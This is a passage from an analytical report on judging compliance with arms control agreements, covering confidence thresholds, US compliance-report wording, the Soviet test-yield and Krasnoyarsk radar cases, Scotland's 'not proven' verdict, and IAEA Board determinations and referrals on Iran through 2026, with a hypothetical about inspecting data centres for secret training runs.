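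The value of d depends partly on the host. Suppose a visit carries a loss of 0.1 and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing nothing. If a visit after a single alarm reveals nothing, the government would have to suspend benefits, at an average loss of 1, so d is 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.2. If the host can make every visit useless, d rises to 1.1 and the government should suspend benefits at once.

Delay also raises d, but only if the host is cheating. Suppose an investigation causes a loss of 0.2 either way, and each week it takes adds 0.1 if a secret training run is under way. If the probability of cheating is 67%, the government should accept an investigation of up to 12 weeks. At 80% it should accept only five weeks, and at 90% about one. The deadline should therefore be shorter when the evidence of cheating is stronger.

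### The wording of American compliance reports

American presidents began reporting to Congress on Soviet compliance in 1984, and their officials developed many terms to describe it. The examples below come from Hafemeister and from *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a set of case studies from an American defence think tank.

| Wording | Subject |
|---|---|
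| "Significant violation of a central element" | The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1988 |
| "Violation" | The same radar, 1985 |
| "Almost certainly" a violation | The same radar, 1984 |
| "Likely" violation | Soviet nuclear test yields, 1987 |
| "Probably" violated | Undeclared SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe, 1991 |
| "May be preparing" a violation | A missile defence of the whole Soviet Union, 1985 |
| "Ambiguous" evidence | Mobile missile-defence equipment, 1985 |
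| "Insufficient" evidence | Testing of air-defence and missile-defence parts together, 1985 |

In these phrases, "likely" and "almost certainly" express confidence that a breach occurred, while "significant" expresses how much it matters. A government needs to know both to choose a response, since confidence affects P and importance affects M, but a single phrase rarely gives both. A "likely violation", for example, could be anything from a paperwork error to a catastrophic breach.

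The State Department's current scale is simpler. In the April 2025 edition, a "violation" is conduct the United States has determined to be contrary to a binding obligation. A "compliance concern" means the United States has reason to believe a state may not have complied, but factual or legal uncertainty remains and it has reached no determination. The second label avoids overstating a case, but it could apply to both a 15% suspicion and an 85% one, and it covers cases left unresolved for any reason, including unclear law.

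A useful scale should move when the evidence does. The American record on this is mixed.

| Subject | Earlier verdict | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet warning radars that passed data to Moscow's missile defences | Possible violation (1992) | No violation (1993) |
| Russia's reported new nerve agent | Not enough information (1993) | Noncompliance, after an attack in Britain (2020) |
| Russia's biological weapons | An offensive programme in violation of the convention (2005) | Unclear whether Russia had met its obligations (2010) |

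A middle verdict worked well in the radar case, where officials raised a doubt and cleared it up within a year. The 1993 verdict on the nerve agent also seems fair, because all the United States had then was published allegations. The United States found Russia noncompliant after someone used such an agent in an attempted assassination in Britain in 2018.

The change on biological weapons is harder to explain. Ford quotes both verdicts but cites no new evidence that would account for the difference. A new administration may have judged the same facts differently or held them to a higher standard, but readers of the public reports could not tell which.

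Public grades can also lag behind private ones. The April 2025 edition repeated a general concern about Chinese nuclear testing and identified no new issues. According to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, it was still the most recent edition in February 2026, when the United States accused China of conducting the 2020 test. The department keeps some findings in secret annexes, so it may have reached a firmer verdict earlier.

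### The "likely violation" over Soviet test yields

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Estimating Soviet yields from seismic waves required a correction for geology, because the rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of the waves' energy than the rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The same explosion therefore looked larger in Kazakhstan, and analysts had to subtract a "bias factor" from the Soviet readings before comparing them with those from Nevada.

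A small mistake in this correction has a large effect on the estimated yield. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield and the correction is too small by 0.2, a 150-kiloton test would look like one of 277 kilotons, and every test above 81 kilotons would seem to break the limit.

Analysts applied the same correction to every test, so a mistake in it would not average out over many tests. If each estimate had its own random error, 20 apparent violations would be far stronger evidence than one. But if the Soviet Union was in breach under the lower correction and in compliance under the higher one, the probability of a violation was the probability that the lower correction was right, however many tests there were.

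The American agencies split three to three over this correction before President Reagan declared a "likely" violation in 1987. According to Hafemeister, the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation was probable, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the defence secretary did. The geophysicists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes had argued for a higher correction. SIPRI's author had already named the superpowers' yield charges against each other as good candidates for alleged violations that never happened.

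In 1988 American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet site by another method, CORRTEX, which uses a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing gives the yield without any assumption about distant rock. The result supported the higher correction and led to the withdrawal of the charge. Hafemeister complains that the measurement would not have been necessary in a more open scientific environment.

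A verdict of "unresolved, because the agencies disagree about the geology" would have been more accurate than "likely violation" and would have pointed directly to the measurement that settled the matter.

### The firm finding on Krasnoyarsk

The case against the Krasnoyarsk radar needed no such correction. Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, each side could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a nationwide missile defence. Such radars took five to seven years to build, so banning them would give years of warning before a defence could be in place.

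American intelligence found the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983. It stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. The only real question was its purpose. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking satellites, and the treaty did not restrict radars used for that. Even critics of Reagan's compliance policy found this explanation unconvincing.

In the treaty's joint commission, Soviet officials also argued that nobody could judge the radar until it was switched on. Accepting this would have left the case unresolved until the radar was almost finished. The treaty restricted where such radars could be built so that neither side would have to wait that long. The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 and a "violation" a year later.

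They were much less sure about what the radar meant. From 1985 they added that it and other activities suggested that the Soviet Union "may be preparing" a nationwide missile defence. This claim now looks weak. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the radar was part of the early-warning network, that its location was chosen for convenience, and that it could not have managed a missile defence. The CIA also judged in 1986 that the radar's main purpose was to detect and track missiles, which would close the last gap in Soviet coverage.

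The United States was right to be firm about the breach and tentative about the motive. A single verdict on both would have either weakened a sound charge or overstated a doubtful one. Before admitting the breach, Moscow spent several years offering to stop construction if the United States halted its radar work in Greenland and Britain.

### Scotland's third verdict

For centuries, Scottish juries could return a verdict of guilty, not guilty or not proven. "Not proven" was an acquittal with the same legal effect as "not guilty", although it sounded like a withheld decision. The accused went free, and nobody had to investigate further. In Chow's terms, the jury was making one of the two final decisions.

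Rachel Ormston and colleagues tested the effect of the third verdict, "not proven", in *Scottish Jury Research* (2019), a study for the Scottish Government with 969 participants on 64 mock juries. The jurors watched a filmed trial for rape or assault and then deliberated. Those who could choose "not proven" were less likely to favour a conviction than those who could choose only "guilty" or "not guilty". Many were unsure what "not proven" meant, and some wrongly believed that, unlike "not guilty", it allowed the authorities to retry the accused.

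The third verdict thus raised the threshold for conviction, just as the option to investigate raises the threshold for suspending benefits. Investigating also lets the government in the data-centre example make a better-informed decision later. The third verdict gave Scottish courts no comparable benefit, although some jurors may have valued the chance to acquit without declaring the accused innocent.

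The Scottish Parliament voted to abolish the "not proven" verdict in September 2025. It also raised the majority needed for a conviction from eight of 15 jurors to ten, so that removing the middle option would not make convictions easier. Negotiators who remove a middle verdict from a treaty would face the same problem, because every doubtful case would have to be judged either a violation or compliance.

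### After detection, what?

In "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that detection deters a state from cheating only if the state expects a damaging response that it cannot discourage, get around or absorb. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises the argument and applies it to later disputes.

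Iklé distinguished measures that restore the balance from measures that punish. If a state secretly builds ten missiles and its rival then builds ten, the rival has restored the balance. The cheating state is no worse off than if it had complied, and it would have gained if nobody had noticed. Iklé described these odds as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Under Avenhaus's condition for compliance, a state that loses nothing when caught will comply only if detection is certain. Iklé thought the injured side could deter cheating only if it was visibly ready to spend more on defence and accept a sharper military competition.

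The decision to build the Krasnoyarsk radar fits his argument. Koch and colleagues conclude that the Soviet leadership expected the United States to detect the radar but assumed that the response would be tolerable, so near-certain detection did not deter it. They recommend that a government identify the most likely violations, and decide how it would respond to each, before it signs an agreement. They concede that officials may not want to be seen planning for failure, but think the plan itself would help deter cheating.

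Roberts adds a problem Iklé did not foresee. American allies often question US evidence of a violation, partly because earlier American charges, such as those about yellow rain, failed to convince them. Roberts suspects they also find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in a punishment. A middle verdict makes it easier to avoid joining, because a government can cite the remaining doubt without saying what it would do if the doubt disappeared.

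### Matching the response to the verdict

An agreement can reduce this temptation by attaching a response to each level of confidence. The table extends the earlier thresholds to five responses, again using invented cost ratios.

| Response | F : M | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 1 : 49 | 2% | Raising the Krasnoyarsk radar in the joint commission, 1983 |
| Access | 1 : 9 | 10% | The American visit to Kumchang-ri, 1999 |
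| Reversible suspension | 3 : 2 | 60% | American countermeasures under New START, 2023 |
| Sanctions | 4 : 1 | 80% | The return of UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 |
| Exit | 19 : 1 | 95% | American withdrawal from the INF Treaty, 2019 |

Even at a probability of 80 or 90%, a cheap and informative visit should usually come before any of the last three.

**Consultation** does not require a finding. Podvig and Woolf point out that a party to the American-Russian treaties could raise a concern in the joint commission without concluding that the other side had broken the rules. Most of these concerns were technical and were resolved by an explanation or a change of procedure.

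**Access** is the natural response to an "unresolved" verdict, provided that the agreement defines what access includes. The 1979 SALT II agreement on long-range weapons prohibited each side from hiding the radio data from its missile tests whenever this would impede verification, but it did not specify which data verification required. When the United States objected to Soviet encryption, the Soviet side reportedly asked which data the Americans needed. American officials were reluctant to answer because a list would have revealed how they collected and analysed the signals.

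**Reversible suspension** suits a probable violation that further investigation cannot settle soon. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications and keeping Russian inspectors out. It stayed within the treaty's limits on weapons and offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance. The U.S. Department of State says international law requires such countermeasures to be proportionate, reversible and accompanied by notice.

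Making a suspension reversible lowers F, the harm from a false suspension. Suppose the accuser lifts a suspension as soon as a visit clears the host, so that a false suspension does 1 unit of harm instead of 3. If M stays at 2, the threshold falls from 60% to 33%. The accuser could then suspend benefits and investigate at the same time, which removes most of the harm from delay.

But a penalty that ends as soon as the cheating stops is close to what Iklé thought would deter nobody. The New START countermeasures did not bring Russia back. Russian officials said they would respect the limits but not exchange data, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Withholding data also leaves both sides knowing less about each other, which makes the next dispute harder to settle. Suspending some other benefit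 would avoid this problem.

**Sanctions and exit** should wait for a firm finding, and even a fairly firm one does not always justify them. In 1990, East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. The Soviet Union had not declared 72 of these missiles, which it said it had transferred to three allies before the treaty took effect. American officials found that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had "probably" broken the rules on elimination. They pressed the countries holding the missiles to destroy them, but refused to delay a much larger treaty on long-range weapons because of them. The German, Czech and Slovak governments agreed to destroy theirs, while Bulgaria gave conflicting answers. This mild response, aimed at the missiles themselves, seems about right for a probable violation that posed little danger.

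### When a middle verdict becomes permanent

The best objection to middle verdicts is that they let everyone avoid deciding. American officials have reported concerns about China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention since 1993, and have addressed Iran's in every report since then. Their concerns about Burma's past nuclear work go back to at least 2011. The *Annual Compliance Report* from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, accuses the State Department of a culture too quick to tolerate noncompliance. SIPRI's chapter quotes an older version of the charge, that the Soviet Union chose violations with "just enough ambiguity" to let an American administration explain them away.

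This last version assumes that Soviet planners were very skilled. SIPRI's author replied that the superpowers had so many weapons that any useful amount of cheating would have been very hard to hide, and that nobody had discovered any. He was right about missiles, but the Soviet biological weapons programme was large, secret and already under way.

Removing the middle verdict would not remove the doubt. At a probability of 60%, a government would have to accept an average loss of 1.2 units when investigating might lose it only 0.2. The narrower problem with the long-running concerns in the American reports is that little follows from them. "Unresolved" is a poor verdict if nobody has the means or the duty to resolve it. The convention has no inspectors, and American and Iranian officials did not discuss the issue in 2024.

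Three rules would help. The first is a deadline for closing a case, which could be shorter when the evidence is stronger. The agreement should allow an extension only if the investigators can say what evidence they expect and when it will arrive. Otherwise either side could keep a case open by asking for one more document.

The second is a duty to grant access, with its own penalty for refusal. The parties can then establish a breach of that duty even if they never learn what was in the building. The refusal is also evidence about the original charge. Suppose a guilty host is twice as likely to refuse as an innocent one. After a single alarm, a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 67% to 80%, and since no visit is possible, suspending benefits is now the best choice. After a split verdict, a refusal raises the probability only from 17% to 30%, so the host should face the penalty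 for refusing but not the one for a secret training run. A compliant host with valuable secrets may accept the smaller penalty rather than risk revealing them, so inspection rules that protect secrets remain important.

The third is a default outcome for when the deadline passes. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights after it failed to meet a 90-day demand, and snapback automatically restored sanctions on Iran because the Security Council did not vote to stop it. If benefits continue after the deadline, a guilty host has a reason to send its records late. If they stop, the accuser has a reason to make requests that no host could satisfy in time.

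The default should therefore depend on why the case is still unresolved. If the host blocked the investigation, doubts should count against it. If the accuser failed to name the site or date that concerned it, the charge should lapse. If both cooperated and the evidence is thin or evenly balanced, the parties should apply the ordinary threshold to the probability they have. At 17%, that means closing the case without a penalty and reopening it only for new evidence.

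## When the IAEA Board reports a state to the Security Council

A threshold can settle a doubtful case only if the parties have agreed on it. The IAEA Board of Governors has judged such cases since 1991 without a settled definition of noncompliance or a numerical threshold. Its record is therefore useful evidence of the standard governments apply when they have to work one out themselves.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges members without recognised nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections covering all their nuclear material. Inspectors check that nobody diverts it to weapons. If something looks wrong, the 35 governments on the Board decide whether it amounts to noncompliance. The Board calls this decision a "finding", but in this report it is a determination, because the inspectors have already established what facts they can.

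### "Shall" and "may"

Two texts govern the Board's decision. Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, in force since 1957, requires inspectors to report noncompliance to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board "shall" then call on the state to remedy any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred", and "shall" report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, sets a different condition for reporting a state and uses a different verb in place of "shall".

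| | Article XII.C | Paragraph 19 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Board has to conclude | Noncompliance occurred | The agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to weapons |
| What follows | The Board "shall" report it | The Board "may" report it |
| Where it fits best | A state caught diverting material or refusing inspections | An investigation that ends without a clear answer |

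The last row follows the 2009 article *Defining Noncompliance* by Carlson, who then headed Australia's safeguards office. He notes that paragraph 19 can also cover clear cases.

The negotiators of the standard agreement doubted that the agency would ever prove diversion. They expected that a state close to exposure would shut the inspectors out and argue about whether that was a breach. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, quotes a negotiating history which says that paragraph 19 was meant to let the Board act "even when it cannot reach a definitive finding of non-compliance". American participants wrote that history in 1984 for their own government, and experts from other countries reviewed it. The committee's official records are not public, so the history is good but not neutral evidence of what the negotiators intended.

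Carlson concludes that "may" empowers the Board to find noncompliance once it has enough suspicion of diversion, and that the usual duty to report then applies. The more natural reading of "may" is that the Board can decide not to report. A practical argument also supports that reading. No inspectorate can completely verify that a large country has diverted nothing, so the trigger in paragraph 19, taken literally, is always partly met, and somebody has to decide when the remaining doubt is large enough to matter.

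Paragraph 19 also protects the accused state. The Board must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to supply more. The negotiators wanted to keep trivial matters away from the Security Council. But a state that wastes its opportunity gives the Board a further reason to act. The burden of production therefore falls on the state once the doubt is serious.

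Even the "shall" in Article XII.C leaves the Board discretion over whether and when to report. It applies only to noncompliance that the Board has found, so the Board can avoid reporting by not making a finding. Carlson points out that the Statute also sets no deadline for the report. The Board has used both options, both times with Iran.

### Three views of the Board's discretion

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department until 2005, wanted to reduce this discretion. His 2009 article "Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance" argued for technical criteria and prompt reporting. The same year, the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, which Australia and Japan sponsored, similarly argued that the IAEA should judge compliance on essentially technical grounds and leave the political consequences to the Security Council.

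The best argument for this view is about incentives. If the Board considers what the Council might do before deciding whether a breach occurred, a state with powerful allies can expect a milder verdict on the same evidence. A state can also bargain over the finding by threatening to expel inspectors. Both tactics offer less to a state that knows in advance what will cause the Board to report it to the Council, and how soon.

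Carlson calls Goldschmidt's approach rigid because, if every breach counted as noncompliance, the Council would be occupied with minor matters such as late paperwork. He thinks the Board should use published guidelines to decide whether a breach has actual or potential significance for nuclear weapons. Australia proposed such guidelines in 2004, but five years later the Board had not adopted any.

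On the evidence, Carlson's standard is the balance of probabilities. In his 2009 article, the agency has to show three things:

- the state failed to declare nuclear material or activity, or removed material from safeguards;
- the failure is significant;
- the purpose is not clearly peaceful.

The burden of proof then shifts to the state to show that it had no military purpose. In 2022 he added the limit that the Board cannot infer a military purpose just because the purpose is unknown. Diversion must still be more likely than not, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

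Bayes' rule shows why the burden of proof should shift further onto the state when the evidence points more strongly to a weapons programme. Suppose a programme is 5% likely beforehand. If an undeclared enrichment plant is 50 times as likely in a state with a programme as in one without, finding the plant raises the probability to 72%, and the state has a lot to explain. If a few grams of undeclared uranium are only three times as likely, finding them raises the probability to 14%. Poor record-keeping is then still the more likely explanation, and the state's failure to find an old record should do little to change that.

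Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, describes the decision as a political judgment guided by precedent, in which either evidence or suspicion has been enough for the Board to act. This description matches what governments on the Board do. They know that a determination may end inspections, split the Council or start a crisis, and it would be odd to require them to ignore these risks.

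The three views disagree more about seriousness than about evidence. Inspectors can report how much uranium a state enriched, but they cannot measure whether the amount deserves the Security Council's attention. Goldschmidt's approach is most convincing for establishing the facts and least convincing for judging their seriousness. Precedent is also a weak guide to seriousness because there have been so few cases.

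### The cases before 2025

| State | Evidence | The Board's conclusion | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspectors uncovered secret uranium enrichment after the Gulf War | Noncompliance | Large majority | The Council condemned Iraq, which was already under sanctions |
| Romania, 1992 | A new government disclosed that its predecessor had secretly separated plutonium | Past noncompliance, reported for information | None | No action needed |
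| North Korea, 1993 | Samples contradicted its account of its plutonium, and it refused access to two sites | Noncompliance, and "not able to verify" that there was no diversion | 28 to 2, 4 abstentions | The Council urged it to comply, without sanctions |
| Libya, 2004 | It admitted a weapons programme and gave it up | Past noncompliance, reported for information | None | The Council welcomed its disarmament |
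| South Korea, 2004 | It disclosed small enrichment and plutonium experiments | "Serious concern", but no noncompliance | None | No referral |
| Egypt, 2005 | Undeclared uranium and small experiments | Concern, but no noncompliance | None | No referral |
| Iran, 2005–06 | Nearly two decades of undeclared work, including enrichment | Noncompliance in September 2005, reported in February 2006 | 22 to 1, 12 abstentions; then 27 to 3, 5 abstentions | Demands, then sanctions |
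| Syria, 2011 | A building that Israel had bombed was "very likely" a reactor | Noncompliance | 17 to 6, 11 abstentions | None |

The Syrian case comes closest to a stated standard of proof. Israel destroyed the building at Dair Alzour in 2007, and Syria then cleared the site and refused most of the agency's requests. Inspectors never saw a reactor, but the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" one, which is more than a balance of probabilities and less than certainty. Seventeen governments considered that enough to report Syria to the Security Council. They were fewer than half of the Board's 35 members, but the resolution needed only a majority of those voting for or against, so the 11 abstentions reduced the number of votes required.

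If the IAEA Board had used the test-ban council's rule of two-thirds of all members, a decision would have needed 24 of 35 votes. The 1993 decision on North Korea and the 2006 report on Iran would still have passed, but the determinations on Iran in 2005 and Syria in 2011 would have failed.

### Why South Korea and Egypt escaped

Nobody seriously disputed that South Korea and Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material, while the central allegation against Syria was only very likely to be true. Yet the Board found only Syria in noncompliance. The probability of a breach alone cannot explain these decisions, which must also have depended on how much the breaches mattered.

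Carlson set out five factors for the first seven of these cases.

| Factor | Romania, Iraq, North Korea, Libya | Iran | South Korea, Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion or evidence of a weapons purpose | Yes | Under investigation | No |
| A programme with possible weapons elements | Yes (planned in Romania) | Yes | No |
| Undeclared production of fissile material | Yes | Yes | Yes, though Egypt separated none |
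| Intention to scale up | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obstruction of safeguards | Only Iraq and North Korea | Yes | No |

Undeclared production appears in every column, so it cannot have been enough for a determination of noncompliance. Obstruction was not necessary either, because Romania and Libya cooperated. Signs of a weapons programme and of an intention to produce more separate the two groups. Carlson adds that South Korea and Egypt had weak regulators, poor training and misunderstandings about the rules, which makes an innocent explanation more plausible.

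This explanation fits the cases well, but that may be weak evidence for it. Carlson judged the factors himself after the Board had decided, and with five factors and only seven cases, a good fit was likely even if the explanation is wrong. A political explanation fits almost as well, since South Korea and Egypt were both US partners with supporters on the Board.

A purely technical rule can't easily explain why the Board found Romania noncompliant but not South Korea. Romania's scientists had separated roughly a tenth of a gram of plutonium, less than South Korea's had. The agency counts 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so a test based on quantity would have excused both. But Romania's new government wanted its predecessor's conduct on record and had nothing to fear from a report "for information", while South Korea worked hard to avoid a noncompliance finding. The harm a finding would cause, as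 well as the gravity of the breach, seems to have affected the Board's decisions.

### Iran's first referral and the closing of its file

Carlson thinks Iran was clearly in noncompliance by 2003, when the agency had documented years of secret work, but the Board did not make that finding until September 2005. He says governments feared that Iran would stop cooperating or leave the NPT, and doubted that the Council could agree on a response. Britain, France and Germany were meanwhile trying to negotiate a solution.

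These were sensible reasons to delay a referral, but they had no bearing on whether Iran had broken its agreement. In September 2005 the Board separated the two questions by finding Iran in noncompliance but leaving open when to report it. In February 2006, 133 days later, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, after Iran had broken the seals on its enrichment equipment. According to the Arms Control Association, the Council first ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, then imposed sanctions when it did not.

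The 2015 nuclear deal required the agency to finish its inquiry into Iran's past weapons research. That December, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and had done some further work later. It assessed that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring certain skills, and found no credible sign of weapons work after 2009. Some questions stayed open, including what Iran had done in a building at the Parchin military site, where satellite pictures and samples did not support Iran's account.

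The Board closed the file on Iran's past nuclear work by consensus, without complete answers. Insisting on them might have caused the nuclear deal to collapse, ending the limits on Iran's current programme. Leaving old questions unanswered probably seemed less harmful than losing those limits. But closing the file could easily be mistaken for resolving the questions, and new evidence soon raised some of them again.

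### The determination of 12 June 2025

IAEA (2025) traces the second Iranian case to 2019, when the agency asked Iran about possible undeclared material at four sites. Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan in 2019 and 2020 and found uranium particles produced by human activity. The fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, had already been extensively cleared.

For the next five years, the Board passed resolutions asking for answers. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) records that in November 2024 the Board again expressed "profound concern" at Iran's failure to provide them. The agency's overall assessment, in the same document, dated 31 May 2025, tied three of the sites to "an undeclared structured nuclear program" that Iran had run until the early 2000s, according to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret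 nuclear activities in Iran* (2025). It also concluded that Iran had stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from that programme at Turquzabad between 2009 and 2018, but nobody could tell the inspectors where all of it had gone.

The agency thus had firm conclusions about past activities but had not established where the material was now. It circulated Iran's reply as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) that the evidence already justified a referral.

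On 12 June, the Board found Iran in noncompliance without reporting it to the Security Council. DW reported that nineteen members voted in favor, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote. The Board found under Article XII.C that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities constituted noncompliance. It also made a finding under paragraph 19 as it appears in Iran's safeguards agreement.

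Under this wording, the Board had to decide only whether Iran had answered the inspectors, and it had a long, well-documented record to judge that by. It did not have to decide the hardest question, whether Iran had diverted material to a weapon. Carlson had argued in 2022 that refusing to cooperate can itself be noncompliance, because it prevents the agency from doing its job.

AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) described the resolution as a warning before a possible referral. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant. The United States and Iran were still negotiating.

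### Bombing and the loss of access

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. An operation of that size must have been planned long before the vote, so the determination is very unlikely to have caused it. But the attacks ended any chance that the warning would work as intended.

Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in late June. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) lists its reasons as safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Iran later agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the Board passed another resolution in November 2025, urging Iran to implement safeguards fully, and that Iran cancelled the agreement in response. Even a resolution without a penalty could therefore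 cause the agency to lose access.

A new war began on 28 February 2026. The Board noted in IAEA (2026) that the agency had been unable to draw its usual conclusion about Iran's nuclear material for its report on 2025. In June 2026, the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it.

The matter was urgent because of how much enriched uranium Iran had. Before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. If enriched further, this would be enough for ten bombs by the agency's yardstick, as Murphy reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency believed that more than 200 kg remained at one site but could not verify this.

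This uncertainty was much more dangerous than the one behind the 2025 determination, which concerned particles linked to a programme that had mostly ended two decades earlier. If Iran still had working centrifuges, it could turn the missing stockpile into weapons within months.

### The referral of 9 September 2026

On 9 September 2026, the Board asked Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, to report its resolutions on Iran to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. Eight members abstained, and one could not vote because it was behind on its dues (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). This decision would also have fallen one vote short under the test-ban council's two-thirds rule.

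It was not obvious which breach the Board was reporting, because the request covered both the June 2025 determination about the old sites and the June 2026 demand about the current stockpile. The Arms Control Association even dates the determination to June 2026 and attributes it to lost access, but according to the Board's resolutions and Murphy's report, the Board made it a year earlier, before the bombing.

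Iran's main objection depends on the dates. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that Iran had committed no noncompliance, and that what others called noncompliance was the result of the American and Israeli attacks. This is a serious answer to the charge about access, but it does not answer the charge about the particles, because that charge rested on conduct between 2019 and the day before the first attack.

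Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that safe entry to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". A clause in the standard safeguards agreement requires the state and the agency to promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their work if safety limits access. Carlson noted in 2022 that nobody had ever invoked it. Even if a damaged tunnel is a good reason for keeping people out, it is a poor reason for not reporting what was inside. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran, adds that Iran had also halted visits to sites nobody had attacked, apart from the Bushehr power plant.

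Iran also has a motive for secrecy that it is less likely to state publicly. An inventory of the surviving uranium might help its enemies find and bomb it. That makes the refusal weaker evidence of diversion than it would be in peacetime. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the initial probability of diversion is 20% and a state that is diverting uranium refuses access 95% of the time. If a compliant state would refuse 20% of the time in peacetime, a refusal raises the probability of diversion to 54%. If a compliant state under attack would refuse 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 23%. The Board can therefore reasonably hold that Iran has breached its duty to admit inspectors and still learn little from that breach about whether Iran is diverting uranium.

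Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral had no legal basis and would politicise a technical matter. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the Statute, which requires the Board to report noncompliance once it has found it. Iran could make a better argument against the finding itself, on the grounds that the Board closed the questions about its old programme in 2015. But the particles came to light only afterwards, and closing one file doesn't excuse a state from answering later questions about undeclared material.

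The charge that the resolution was political has more substance. Four governments drafted it, and one of them had bombed the sites that inspectors now wanted to enter. Other states therefore have good reason to examine the accusers' motives, but those motives don't change what inspectors found in their samples.

### What the Security Council has done

When the referral arrived, Council members no longer agreed on whether the Iranian nuclear issue was still before them. Most held that snapback had restored the sanctions a year earlier. Russia and China still rejected this and held that the Council had finished with the subject. At a meeting before the referral, members had to vote on the agenda, which they adopted by 11 to 2 with two abstentions, according to UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation*.

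The day after the Board's vote, Russia and China opposed an effort to revive the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later they vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the expert panel that monitors the sanctions, which had 11 votes in favour (Anadolu, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The first Council decision on Iran after the referral therefore removed a source of evidence about compliance. The United States said it would turn to appointing a chair for the committee and updating the sanctions lists.

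UN rules require the General Assembly to debate every veto. In the debate on the Iran veto, China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

The Council discussed the referral on 27 October. Grossi asked Iran for information and access "without any further delay" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). He also said there was no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). Russia rejected the meeting's legality, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The Council had taken no new measure by the time the Board met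 again in November.

By then, the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at Bushehr. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out. Najafi replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) described a confidential report in which the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant in 2025, but no inspector had ever been inside.

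### The standard the Board applies

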